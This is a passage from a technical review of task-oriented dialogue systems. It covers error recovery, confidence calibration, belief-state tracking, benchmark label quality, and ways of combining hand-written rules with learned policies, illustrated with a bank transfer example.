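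*Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System* (Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander, 2012) tested moving on after an error in a conversation with no task to complete. Fifty-eight people talked to a robot tour guide, running on a laptop, about three items displayed in a university building. Whenever three questions had gone by without a real error, the software deliberately discarded one. One version always asked the visitor to repeat the question. Others offered more information about the item, or pretended to have forgotten to mention something.

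Visitors rated communication higher when the system mixed strategies than when it asked them to repeat themselves, but their enjoyment and frustration didn't differ significantly between those two versions. The trial didn't show that any single way of moving on did better than asking for repeats. That comparison is hard to interpret because the single-strategy versions ran out of material sooner and fell back on asking for repeats.

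All three studies support moving on over automatically asking the user to repeat, but not in every situation. Skantze's operators gained nothing from moving on unless they asked a question. RoomLine sometimes moved on to a yes-or-no question about one room, and the answer to that is probably easier to recognise than most. RoomLine could also move on only where there was another way to reach the same goal. For example, a caller who never gets to state a room size can still turn down a room that is too small. A payment can't go ahead without a recipient, so the bank's system could ask about the account first only if it came back to the recipient afterwards.

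Moving on can also mislead people. A relevant next question is one of Clark and Schaefer's forms of positive evidence of understanding, so a system that moves on smoothly appears to have understood even when it hasn't. Skantze's users believed afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them. This does little harm when the next landmark will expose the mistake. But if a customer adds "only if his rent hasn't gone through" and the system goes straight on to ask for the account, the customer will reasonably assume that the condition is in place. RoomLine avoided this by saying "Sorry, I didn't catch that" before its new question. Asking for a repeat is even less useful when the customer is typing, because they will probably send the same words again.

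### Can an LLM supply the confidence score?

The thresholds depend on a confidence score that tracks correctness. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the values scored 0.9 are right. Skantze warned that a speech recogniser's raw scores aren't probabilities. *Knowing What You Know* (2020) combined several neural trackers to get better-calibrated scores, so that a system could ask questions when it was unsure. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) addressed the same problem for slot values that an LLM fills in.

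Developers can estimate an LLM's confidence by asking the model to state it, sampling many answers and counting how often they agree, or reading the probabilities that the model assigns to words. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on four open models in guessing games where each turn added a clue. When Llama 3.1 8B had to guess a city, it was right on 14.5% of turns, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 percentage points. Its confidence also didn't rise as it received more clues. The average gap for the 70B version was 66 points.

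The researchers' own method is to ask the model whether the clues leave only one possible answer, instead of whether its answer is right. This cut the smaller model's error in the city game to 35 points, though counting agreement worked better in another game. The researchers' question is also more useful for the bank, because a model may correctly guess John Abbott from "send $100 to John" when nothing has ruled out John Mwangi, and a system that acted on that guess would be right by luck.

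Confidence scores can also become less reliable when the user disagrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to get it to change its answers. They measured its confidence by the probabilities of the words it generated. Calibration error rose by 10 to 20 points on three sets of questions, including a rise from 6 to 26 on one of them. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence went up, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

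Unlike a quiz opponent, a bank customer who says "No, Mwangi" is the best authority on whom they meant. Deferring to the customer is more dangerous when they insist on something the bank's records contradict, such as a higher daily limit.

An error of that size would make the thresholds unreliable. The system accepts a value with a score of 0.96 because it is above the threshold of 0.944. If that score is 26 percentage points too high, the value is right only 70% of the time. Accepting it then has an expected penalty of 6, compared with 1.6 for confirming it.

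Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state, which kept the calibration error below 10 points at every turn. To do the same, a bank would need access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong. An error of several points would still be far too large for a threshold of 0.995. Stronger models may do better, since these were small by current standards, but a bank would need thousands of checked transfers to tell whether those scored 0.995 were correct 99.5% of the time or only 99%.

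The bank doesn't need the score for payments if it explicitly confirms every transfer, as Let's Go did with every value. If a wrong transfer carries a penalty of 200, confirming a value that is 99% likely to be right has an expected penalty of 1.02, compared with 2 for accepting it. The bank can keep the score for decisions where a mistake does less harm, such as whether to check which branch a customer means before reading out its opening hours.

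## How does a state tracker recover from a wrong value?

A confirming question catches some wrong values before the system acts on them. The others stay in the dialogue state until the customer says something that conflicts with them. How well the system then recovers depends on what its state tracker has kept.

The simplest tracker keeps the latest value for each slot and overwrites the one before. Other trackers keep several candidate values, each with a score. A tracker with a full belief state keeps a probability for every state the conversation could be in.

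Suppose a traveller phones to book a flight to Boston and the recogniser returns "Austin". The system asks "To Austin?" and the traveller says no. A latest-value tracker now has nothing in the slot, so the system must ask for the city again. If the tracker had also kept Boston as a less probable candidate, the system could offer it straight away. Young and colleagues count this among the main advantages of keeping probabilities. An objection lowers the probability of the leading candidate and another takes its place, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate routine for backtracking.

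### How a belief changes from turn to turn

After each turn, the tracker calculates a new probability for every possible state:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

- s is a possible state before the turn and s′ is a possible state after it. In this example, the state is just the city the traveller wants.
- b(s) is the old probability of s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of s′.
- a is the system's last action, such as asking "Where to?"
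- o is the observation, which here is the city the recogniser returned.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the state has moved from s to s′, for instance because the traveller now prefers another city.
- Σ_s adds up the results for every earlier state s.
- P(o | s′, a) is the chance that the recogniser would return o if s′ were the true state.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The tracker works out the right-hand side for every s′, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

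Suppose the only possible cities are Austin and Boston, both equally likely at first, and the recogniser is right 70% of the time. If the traveller never changes their mind, the sum reduces to the old probability of each city. The recogniser first returns "Austin". The product for Boston is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and for Austin 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so Boston's new probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3. The recogniser then returns "Boston" on each of the next two turns.

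| Recogniser returns | Latest-value tracker stores | Belief in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| (before the call) | nothing | 0.5 |
| Austin | Austin | 0.3 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.5 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.7 |

The latest-value tracker switches to Boston at the second turn, when the evidence is evenly split. By the third turn both trackers favour Boston, but only the belief state records a 30% chance that Boston is wrong. Under the illustrative penalties used earlier for confirmation, the system should still check. "Boston" results would have to outnumber "Austin" results by at least four before the system could accept Boston without asking.

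This update is one half of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The next state depends only on the current state and the system's action ("Markov"), and the system sees only evidence about the state ("partially observable"). The other half gives each action a reward that depends on the true state, and the policy picks the actions with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the conversation. In *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations*, Williams, Poupart and Young (2005) used a POMDP to weigh the penalty for asking another question against the penalty for committing to the wrong goal. They split the state into what the user wants, what the user has just done and how far the conversation has got, which lets a developer estimate how people behave separately from how often the recogniser errs. On a small test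 problem, the resulting policies did better than hand-written ones.

Real systems have too many states for the exact calculation. Young and colleagues put the number at over ten billion in even a moderately sized system. Some trackers therefore keep only the N most likely states, which is like running N ordinary dialogue systems in parallel, each with its own interpretation of what the user said. Others keep every value but treat the slots as mostly unrelated, and so miss, for example, that most of a town's restaurants are in its centre. If a tracker with a short list drops the right city, an objection from the traveller can't bring that city back unless the recogniser returns it again.

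### When the traveller changes their mind

In the example above, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the belief, so "Boston, Boston, Austin" also ends with Boston at 0.7. That is sensible if the last result was a recognition error. But if the traveller has decided to go to Austin instead, the latest-value tracker gets the destination right, unlike the more sophisticated one. Williams and colleagues point out that conflicting evidence can always come from either a recognition error or a change of mind.

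The designer can allow for users changing their minds through the transition probability P(s′ | s, a). If there is a 10% chance of a switch between turns, "Boston, Boston, Austin" leaves the probability of Boston at 0.57, instead of 0.70 with a fixed goal. A second "Austin" lowers it to 0.35, instead of 0.50. The tracker follows real changes faster, but a recognition error also shifts its probabilities more.

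No choice of probability removes this trade-off, because the name of a city doesn't indicate why the traveller said it. The rest of the sentence often does, and "Actually, make it Austin" is strong evidence of a change. But a tracker that receives only the slot value, "Austin", can't use that evidence.

### When the same error comes back

The belief update also assumes that observations are independent given the true state. Suppose the traveller wants Austin, but the recogniser handles their accent badly and returns "Boston" every time. After two turns the belief in Boston is 0.84, and after five it is nearly 0.99.

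If the second result is always a copy of the first, the belief should stay at 0.70 however often the traveller repeats the name. If it is a copy half the time and independent otherwise, two results should raise the belief to only 0.75. Young and colleagues say that users benefit from persisting under their approach, but only while the correct interpretation keeps appearing somewhere in the recogniser's list of candidates. If "Austin" never appears, repeating it raises the system's belief in the wrong city. Asking the traveller to spell the name or press a key would help more, because it provides a different kind of evidence.

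Asking the same LLM to check its own reading has a similar problem, because the second reading uses the same text and model. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, tested this with five open models in simulated conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. Each model wrote a database query from the conversation. In one version, the same model then wrote out everything the user currently wanted, and code built a new query from that.

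About 35% of the new queries were completely right, but the rate was 50% when the original query was right and 21% when it was wrong. The two readings were therefore not independent. Some conversations are harder than others, which is one reason agreement between two readings is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that always used the second reading would repair some wrong queries but break half of the correct ones.

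### What the tracking challenges found

*The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) reviews three public competitions that gave researchers common data for comparing trackers, which they had lacked for years. Entrants received recorded conversations between people and dialogue systems, including the recogniser's output at each turn. Their trackers had to give a probability for each candidate value of what the user wanted. The organisers measured how often the top candidate was right and how far the probabilities were from the truth, so they penalised confident errors more than less confident ones.

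The first competition used calls to bus information lines. The second used restaurant searches in which callers could change their minds, and the third added other kinds of venue, with very little training data for them. One of the simple hand-written baselines kept, for each slot, the value with the highest recognition score so far. It was surprisingly hard to beat. On two of the four test sets in the first competition, fewer than half of the 27 entries did better than the simple baselines. Trackers trained on calls to some systems often did poorly on calls to another, where callers heard different prompts and the confidence scores meant something different.

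Three advances came out of the series, according to the review. Researchers moved from generative models, such as the belief update above, to discriminative ones, which learn directly from labelled conversations how likely each candidate is. They adopted models of the sequence of turns. They also began to feed the recogniser's output straight into the tracker, without a separate language understanding component. The move to discriminative models can help with repeated errors, because a discriminative tracker doesn't have to multiply probabilities as if every result were independent. If a third "Boston" adds little evidence in the training calls, the tracker can learn to give it little weight.

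### Joint goal accuracy, and what the labels do to it

Researchers now usually report joint goal accuracy, a strict measure that gives the share of turns at which every slot in the state is right. If a tracker gets each of ten slots right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole state is right in only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of turns.

In practice, errors cluster in the same turns, so a tracker gets the whole state right more often than it would if errors were independent. The standard test is MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a tourist in Cambridge and another plays the system. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) reports that a tracker called SimpleTOD got 96.97% of individual slots right. With 30 independent slots, it would have got the whole state right in 40% of turns, but it did so in 57%.

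Joint goal accuracy also makes recovery look easier than it is. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) points out that after a tracker makes a mistake, it next reads the reply of a human who understood the user correctly, which may reveal the right answer. A live system would have replied based on its own mistake. Andreas and colleagues therefore also counted the turns before the first error, which was about three for both their own tracker and an established one.

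*Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still describes MultiWOZ as the basis of much current progress, but recent scores on it differ widely. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) reports one of the lowest. *Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) reports some of the highest, including one for a model trained to use a varied set of retrieved examples. *GEM* (Zhu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores in between for a system in which small trained models pick the slots in use and an LLM fills in their values.

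| Source | Tracker | MultiWOZ version | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* | Claude | 2.1 | 27.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with examples | 2.2 | 38.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trained slot models plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.2 | 65.2% |
| Lin | ChatGPT-4o | 2.4 | 83.2% |
| Lin | Model trained on retrieved examples | 2.4 | 89.4% |

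Part of the gap comes from differences between versions of the test. One older tracker that Ye and colleagues tested scored 49.7% on version 2.2 and 61.9% on version 2.4. That 12-point difference is much smaller than the 45 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with examples on version 2.2 and ChatGPT-4o on version 2.4. Differences in prompting and in how researchers matched answers to labels probably explain much of the rest. The jump from 38.4% to 65.2% suggests that Claude could usually find the values but often filled different slots than the annotators did. Both LLMs are well behind the best models of late 2026, so neither score shows what an LLM can do now.

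Much of the apparent error comes from wrong labels. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) corrected the states attached to 17.3% of user utterances. Ye and colleagues, working from version 2.1, then changed the labels of 41% of the turns used for validation and testing, and the scores of eight existing trackers rose by 5 to 17 points. The joint goal accuracy of the best tracker, STAR, rose from 56.4% to 73.6%, so relabelling removed 40% of its apparent errors, compared with 11% for SimpleTOD. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (2019) attributed 56% of another tracker's errors on version 2.1 to wrong labels or disagreement between annotators.

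Some wrong labels survive in version 2.4. In an example from *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024), a user accepts the system's recommendation of All Saints Church, but the label omits the church. Other cases have no clear answer. Ye and colleagues ask whether "the hotel does not need to have internet" means that the user wants a hotel without internet or doesn't care. When a tracker scores close to 90%, such cases could make up a large part of the remaining errors, and a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one tracker is better than another.

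### Repairing a value by editing the record

When people correct themselves, they usually restate only the part that was wrong. In one of Andreas and colleagues' examples, a user asks what time their planning meeting is on Tuesday, hears the answer and says, "Sorry, I meant all-hands." The correction doesn't mention Tuesday or ask for a time, but the user clearly expects both to carry over.

Their system stores each request as a small program, drawn as a graph of linked steps: find an event with this name on this day, then return its start time. A trained model translates the correction into an operation called "revise", which takes three arguments:

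- which earlier computation to change (here, the last request)
- which part of it to replace (the name of the event)
- what to put there ("all-hands")

The engine makes a modified copy of the original request, runs it and returns the new time. The original stays in the graph, so the user can still refer to it.

The same operation handles requests that fail. If a user asks what they have on February 30, the engine can't build the date, so the system says there is no such day and asks whether they meant another. "I meant March" replaces the month, while "I meant February 28" replaces the whole date. The designer doesn't need a separate script for either answer. A revision can also conflict with the existing record. If a meeting runs from 3:00 to 3:30 and the user says "make it 45 minutes", the system has to drop either the start time or the end time.

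Andreas and colleagues tested this on 41,517 conversations about calendars, weather, places and people. On turns that revised an earlier request, their model produced the right program 56.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a version that had to write out the full program each time. Neither rate is high enough for a bank to rely on. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) notes that richer programs make language understanding harder, and that the annotation probably took thousands of hours.

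Slot-based trackers can also make edits. For each slot, SOM-DST, another of the trackers that Ye and colleagues tested, either keeps the old value, updates it, deletes it or records that the user doesn't care. This avoids regenerating 30 values at every turn, but if the tracker wrongly keeps a value, the error stays in the state.

Dokme and Heck applied the idea of editing to an LLM's actions. Their controller starts from the query the model has written. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that each slot belongs in the query. The controller proposes adding a missing slot if the probability is above 0.70 and deleting an existing one if it is below 0.50, and otherwise leaves the model's choice alone. Rules then check these proposals. They block a deletion if the user's words still support the slot, and they replace a value only if the user has since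 given a different one with a phrase that signals a change.

| | Correct queries left correct | Wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Same LLM writes out the full state | 50% | 21% |
| Separately trained tracker writes out the full state | 65% | 40% |
| Controller edits the LLM's query | 97% | 40% |

The controller fixed as many queries as the separate tracker and broke far fewer. It raised the share of fully correct queries from 32% to 62%. Task success rose less, from 27% to 37%. Even queries built from the true state raised it only to 42%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. The controller also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank usually won't have if it rents its model from another company.

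### What a record allows that a transcript doesn't

A transcript keeps everything the customer said, including what they have since taken back, so "Abbott" is still there after the customer says "sorry, I meant Mwangi". Dokme and Heck found that in eight open models, the old mention of a value continued to influence the output after the user had replaced it. Four turns after the change, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. Hiding the old mention from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected 47 of the 121 queries in which it had used an outdated value.

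With an explicit record, the bank's code can change the recipient to John Mwangi without changing the $100 or the savings account. If the code keeps earlier versions of the record, as the dataflow system does, it can restore the previous one when the customer says "no, Abbott was right," as long as the payment hasn't gone out. An employee investigating a complaint can see which turn changed the recipient, without guessing how a model interpreted the conversation.

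The bank's rules can also test the values in a record. For example, a rule could clear the "confirmed" field whenever the recipient or the amount changes. Without that field, the model has to work out from the transcript that the customer's earlier "yes" applied to a different payment.

However, such a rule depends on the accuracy of the record. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) used hand-written constraints to find MultiWOZ-style conversations that contradicted themselves or the database. When the values came from human annotations, the constraints classified 91.6% of the conversations correctly. When GPT-4o extracted the values, accuracy fell to 75.9%, mostly because of extraction errors. A bank can reduce this risk by showing the customer the record itself before releasing the money, so that the customer checks the same recipient and amount that the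 rules tested.

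## How were hand-written rules combined with learned policies?

Even with an accurate dialogue state, the system must choose what to do next. A designer can write the policy for making that choice by hand, or software can learn it from conversations. A hand-written policy is predictable, but its author has to guess how callers will react to each question. A learned policy can pick up those reactions from data, but it may also do things no designer would allow, such as saying goodbye before the caller has spoken.

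Between 2000 and 2017, researchers tried several ways of combining the two. They differed mainly in how much the hand-written part could forbid.

### Leaving a few choices open

NJFun was a telephone service at AT&T Labs that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It asked for an activity, a place and a time of day, then searched a database. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) fixed every choice they considered obvious, such as when to greet the caller and when to run the search. They left open only two kinds of choice on which experts disagreed: whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm a value or move on.

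NJFun described each point in a call with seven features, including which value it was asking for, how many times it had asked and the recogniser's confidence. These features gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them, NJFun could choose between two actions, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

To search them, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and works out which actions tend to earn more. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version of NJFun that chose at random whenever it had a choice. A call earned a reward of 1 if NJFun searched for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The researchers then counted how often each action led from one state to another and used the counts to calculate the value of every action:

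Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

- Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and the best available actions from then on.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the share of times that action a in state s led to state s′.
- max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in that next state.

Suppose confirming a town has a 75% chance of leading to a state worth 0.6 and a 25% chance of leading to one worth −0.2. Confirming is then worth 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4. If moving on is worth 0.3, the learned policy confirms.

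The resulting policy began with an open question and usually switched to a narrower one if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed values with low confidence scores, but the cut-off depended on the slot and on how the call had gone so far.

Twenty-one other employees then made 124 calls to NJFun with the learned policy. The share of calls in which the system searched for exactly the right things rose from 52% to 64%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Callers' ratings of the system didn't change significantly. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* by Singh, Kearns and colleagues (2000), a shorter account of the same experiment, gives 63% instead of 64%. The difference is probably rounding, since both papers report an average reward of 0.274, which works out at 63.7%.

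Lemon, Georgila and Henderson point out in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* that the 52% came from a system that chose at random. A designer would presumably have done better. Singh and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in the training calls whose random choices matched one of five standard policies from start to finish. They found between 5 and 15 calls for each. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67, well above the averages for four of the standard policies. The fifth, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27, but its difference from the learned policy wasn't significant.

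Even this comparison is biased toward the learned policy, because the researchers chose that policy using the same calls. In its live test, the learned policy averaged 0.27, the same as the simple policy that always confirmed. Eleven calls are too few to show that the two policies perform equally well, but the experiment doesn't show that learning did better than a sensible designer would have.

Beginners didn't benefit either. On callers' first two tasks, the success rate fell from 66% to 55%, though this could be chance. On the last four, it rose from 46% to 69%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited experienced callers because most of the training calls came from people who had already practised. But callers seem to have done the tasks in the same order, so the tasks could also explain the difference.

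Lemon and colleagues compared a learned policy with a fully hand-written one in a tourist information system called TownInfo. Eighteen people held 180 conversations. They believed they had completed 81.8% of their tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with the hand-written one, and the learned policy took about three fewer turns. The learned policy had been trained on flight bookings, and the researchers transferred it to TownInfo by matching slots, so a question about the destination city became one about the type of food.

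The learned policy could skip a slot it had trouble filling, whereas the hand-written one always came back to it. Skipping was fairly harmless in TownInfo, which listed only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants. If the system never found out what price a user wanted, it could show them everything. The researchers acknowledge that a designer could also have written a rule for skipping slots, but the learned policy drew their attention to the idea.

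### Nominating actions for a learned policy

NJFun was small enough that its designers could list two actions for each of its 42 states. A larger system needs a program to generate the list, and many companies already had one in their hand-written dialogue manager. Williams used this approach in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* to improve a telephone dialler at AT&T Labs. Callers could say the name of any of 50,000 employees to be connected.

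Williams wanted the benefits of learning while guaranteeing that the system would follow business rules. For example, a ticket machine should never print a ticket before asking where the journey starts. A designer could penalize the policy for breaking that rule, but the policy could still break it whenever the expected gain was larger than the penalty.

In Williams's design, a hand-written controller and a belief state run side by side. The controller follows the conversation in the ordinary way, but at each turn it nominates one or more permitted actions instead of choosing one itself. The belief state holds a probability for each person the caller might want. A learned function then scores the nominated actions, and the system takes the one with the highest score:

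m* = argmax Q(x, a_m), for m from 1 to M

- a_1 to a_M are the actions that the controller has nominated.
- x is a short list of features, such as the probability that the top name is right and whether several employees share it.
- Q(x, a_m) is the estimated total reward for taking action a_m.
- m* is the number of the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a caller asks for a name that several employees share. The controller nominates three actions, and the learned function scores them: asking for the name again (11), asking for the city (14) and confirming the most likely person (13). The system asks for the city. The learned function might give an immediate transfer a score of 16, but the system doesn't consider a transfer because the controller hasn't nominated it.

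The dialler's controller allowed only one action at the start, asking for a name. It allowed a question about the city only if the most likely name was ambiguous, and a question about the type of phone only if the person had both an office phone and a mobile. It allowed a transfer only after the system had tried to confirm the name. This last rule didn't require the caller to say yes, so the belief state and the learned function had to handle the answer. A bank would need a stricter rule that permits a payment only after the customer has agreed.

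The learned function's reward subtracted 1 for each system action, added 20 for a correct transfer and subtracted 20 for a wrong one. Since a correct transfer scored 40 more than a wrong one, asking an extra question raised the expected reward if it increased the chance of a correct transfer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Williams compared three versions of the dialler: the original hand-written one, the combined one, and a learned one that could take any action at any time. The last two trained on between 10 and 10,000 simulated calls. Williams repeated the training ten times for each amount of data and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 more simulated calls.

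With enough training, both learned versions completed more calls than the hand-written dialler and levelled off at about the same success rate. The version with rules needed far fewer training calls to get there, and its results varied less between runs. The rules therefore neither stopped the policy from doing anything useful nor improved on what the unrestricted version eventually learned.

These results depend on the simulator, because Williams trained and tested the policies on the same one. Real callers may behave differently. Williams installed one of the policies on the laboratory's telephone system, but the paper reports no results from those calls.

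The design also has a technical weakness, because the features in x don't fully determine which actions the controller will nominate. Two moments in a call can have identical features even though the controller permits a transfer in only one. The learned function gives both the same value, so its estimate of future reward may be wrong.

### Writing the rules and learning the numbers

Pierre Lison of the University of Oslo combined rules and learning in a way that forbids nothing outright. In *Structured Probabilistic Modelling for Dialogue Management*, Lison (2013) proposes "probabilistic rules", in which a designer writes the conditions and data supply the numbers. *A hybrid approach to dialogue management based on probabilistic rules* (Lison, 2015) gives two examples for a robot that takes spoken instructions:

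- If the user has asked for an action, doing it is worth 5. Otherwise, doing it is worth −5.
- If the user has made a request or asked a question, asking them to repeat it is worth 1.

Suppose the robot's belief state gives a probability of 0.7 that the user said "stop" and 0.3 that they said something that was neither a request nor a question. Stopping is worth 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2, and asking for a repeat is worth 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so the robot stops. If the probability of "stop" is p, stopping is worth 10p − 5 and asking is worth p, so asking is better when p is below about 0.56. The designer doesn't have to set this threshold, because it follows from the values in the rules, which the system can learn.

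Each rule also covers many cases. The first rule applies to stopping, turning left and picking up a box, so the system needs to learn only two numbers for all of them. A conventional statistical model may need separate numbers for each instruction in each situation.

The system adds up the values from all the rules, so one rule can outweigh another. A value of −5 makes the robot less likely to do something the user hasn't asked for, but another rule worth 8 could more than offset it. Lison's rules therefore constrain the system less than Williams's controller does. A bank that wanted to prevent all unconfirmed payments would have to add a separate ban.

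Lison tested the approach with a small humanoid robot called Nao. People had to guide it by voice across a table, past imaginary walls, and get it to fetch an object. Lison built three dialogue managers for this task. The hand-written one was a finite-state script with 16 states and fixed confidence thresholds. The statistical one had 433 parameters to learn, and the one with probabilistic rules had 28. Lison trained the last two to imitate the choices of a person who secretly controlled the robot in ten sessions.

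Lison trained three dialogue managers on nine of ten sessions and tested them on the tenth. The manager with probabilistic rules matched the operator most often. Thirty-seven people then used all three managers, in varying order.

| | Hand-written script | Statistical model | Probabilistic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human operator | 43.7% | 54.9% | 71.8% |
| Requests to repeat, per conversation | 18.7 | 12.2 | 0 |
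| Requests to confirm, per conversation | 9.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Instructions the user had to repeat | 3.7 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Length in minutes and seconds | 6:18 | 7:13 | 5:24 |
| How natural it felt, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Lison used 15 measures over the whole trial. The probabilistic rules were significantly better than both alternatives on seven and ahead by smaller margins on six. The hand-written script was slightly ahead on the other two.

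The statistical model handled common situations well but got stuck in situations missing from its training sessions. The hand-written script often needed several repetitions before the speech recogniser's confidence was high enough for it to act. With probabilistic rules, the robot could combine weak evidence from speech with what was likely in the circumstances. It had also learned to ask "Should I do X?", which participants found less irritating than being asked to repeat themselves.

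The trial couldn't measure whether the rules helped people succeed, because participants had no time limit and could keep trying until they finished. Lison also built all three managers, and someone else might have written a better script. The statistical model was at a particular disadvantage because its 433 parameters were estimated from fewer than 1,000 turns. Lison warns that a domain with plenty of training data may not need the expert knowledge in the rules.

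### Masking a neural network's output

*Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) applied the idea of a permitted list to a neural network. The network is recurrent, so it carries a summary of the conversation from turn to turn, and it learns what that summary should contain. After each user message, it produces a probability for every action the system could take. An action is either a call to another program or a sentence template, such as "<city>, right?", in which code fills in the names and numbers.

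A developer can also write code that produces an action mask, a list with a 1 for every permitted action and a 0 for every forbidden one. The system multiplies each probability by its entry in the mask and divides by the total:

p′_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

Here p_i is the network's probability for action i, m_i is its entry in the mask, and p′_i is the new probability. For example, a customer has asked the bank to send $100 to John while there are still two possible Johns:

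| Action | Network | Mask | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the transfer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which John | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ask for the account | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Hand over to an employee | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each one by 0.50 makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The system takes the most probable action and asks which John the customer means. The mask must permit at least one action, because otherwise the total is zero and the division fails.

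A mask can hide how much probability the network gave to actions the rules forbid. If the network had given the masked transfer 0.98 and the other three actions 0.010, 0.008 and 0.002, those three would have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 after masking. This looks like an ordinary distribution, but it comes from the remaining 2% of the network's output, where the network may have learned very little. To notice such cases, a developer needs to record how much probability the mask removed.

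Masks reduce the training data needed because the network doesn't have to learn what the code already rules out. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a system that offers a venue before the user has said what they are looking for. Without a mask, the policy has to learn from experience to avoid this.

Williams and colleagues tested their networks on two sets of restaurant conversations. One was artificial, and every version of the network and a set of hand-written rules got every turn right. The other came from real people talking to experimental systems. A turn counted as correct only if the network's reply exactly matched the recorded one. Some versions of the network also received word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent similar words in similar ways.

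| On conversations with real people | Turns right | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules alone | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Network | 54.0% | 1.2% |
| Network with mask | 53.1% | 1.9% |
| Network with embeddings | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| Network with embeddings and mask | 52.7% | 1.5% |

The best earlier learned system got 51.1% of turns right. The new design matched earlier models with 200 training conversations instead of 1,618. The mask doesn't fully explain that reduction, since code also kept track of names and prices, and the templates limited the network to 58 possible actions. The developers wrote about 250 lines of code in total. On the artificial conversations, the mask and the embeddings substantially reduced the training data the network needed.

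With the full training set, however, the mask brought no clear gain on conversations with real people. Turn accuracy was slightly lower with it, but the share of completely correct conversations was slightly higher. The test may partly explain this, because the systems in the test recordings used a deliberately different policy from those in the training recordings. A mask based on common sense is also scored as wrong whenever the recorded system took an action the mask forbids, even if that action was a poor choice.

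The researchers then compared a network with the rules Microsoft relied on in its text-based support system. Customer support professionals had supplied the system's flow charts. The researchers reviewed its conversations with customers and marked whether each action was the best one available. The rules handled 64.9% of the test conversations about forgotten passwords without a mistake, and 42.1% of those about being unable to get into an account.

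A network trained on about 30 labelled conversations did better than these rules, more often going further before its first mistake. In this support system, any question could reasonably follow any other, so the researchers saw no obvious rule to put in a mask and didn't use one.

The comparison used recorded conversations, so no customer talked to the network. Whenever the old rules had made a mistake, the researchers replaced it with the right action and discarded the rest of the conversation, because they couldn't know how the customer would have answered. The conversations were also short, averaging 2.2 system turns.

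The old rules still contributed a good deal to the network's success. The network could choose only from replies that the system already used. The researchers also used the flow charts to generate artificial conversations in which the customer gives only expected answers, and added these to the training data. This improved the network's results, especially for account access, where the flow chart was large and there were only 56 real training conversations.

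Other developers adapted the design for an Alexa Prize chatbot, described in *Alquist 2.0* (2020), and hand-coded its mask. The chatbot's code could also prevent a whole topic from starting, for instance if the topic needed a film director's name that wasn't in the database.

### What rules add when there is more data

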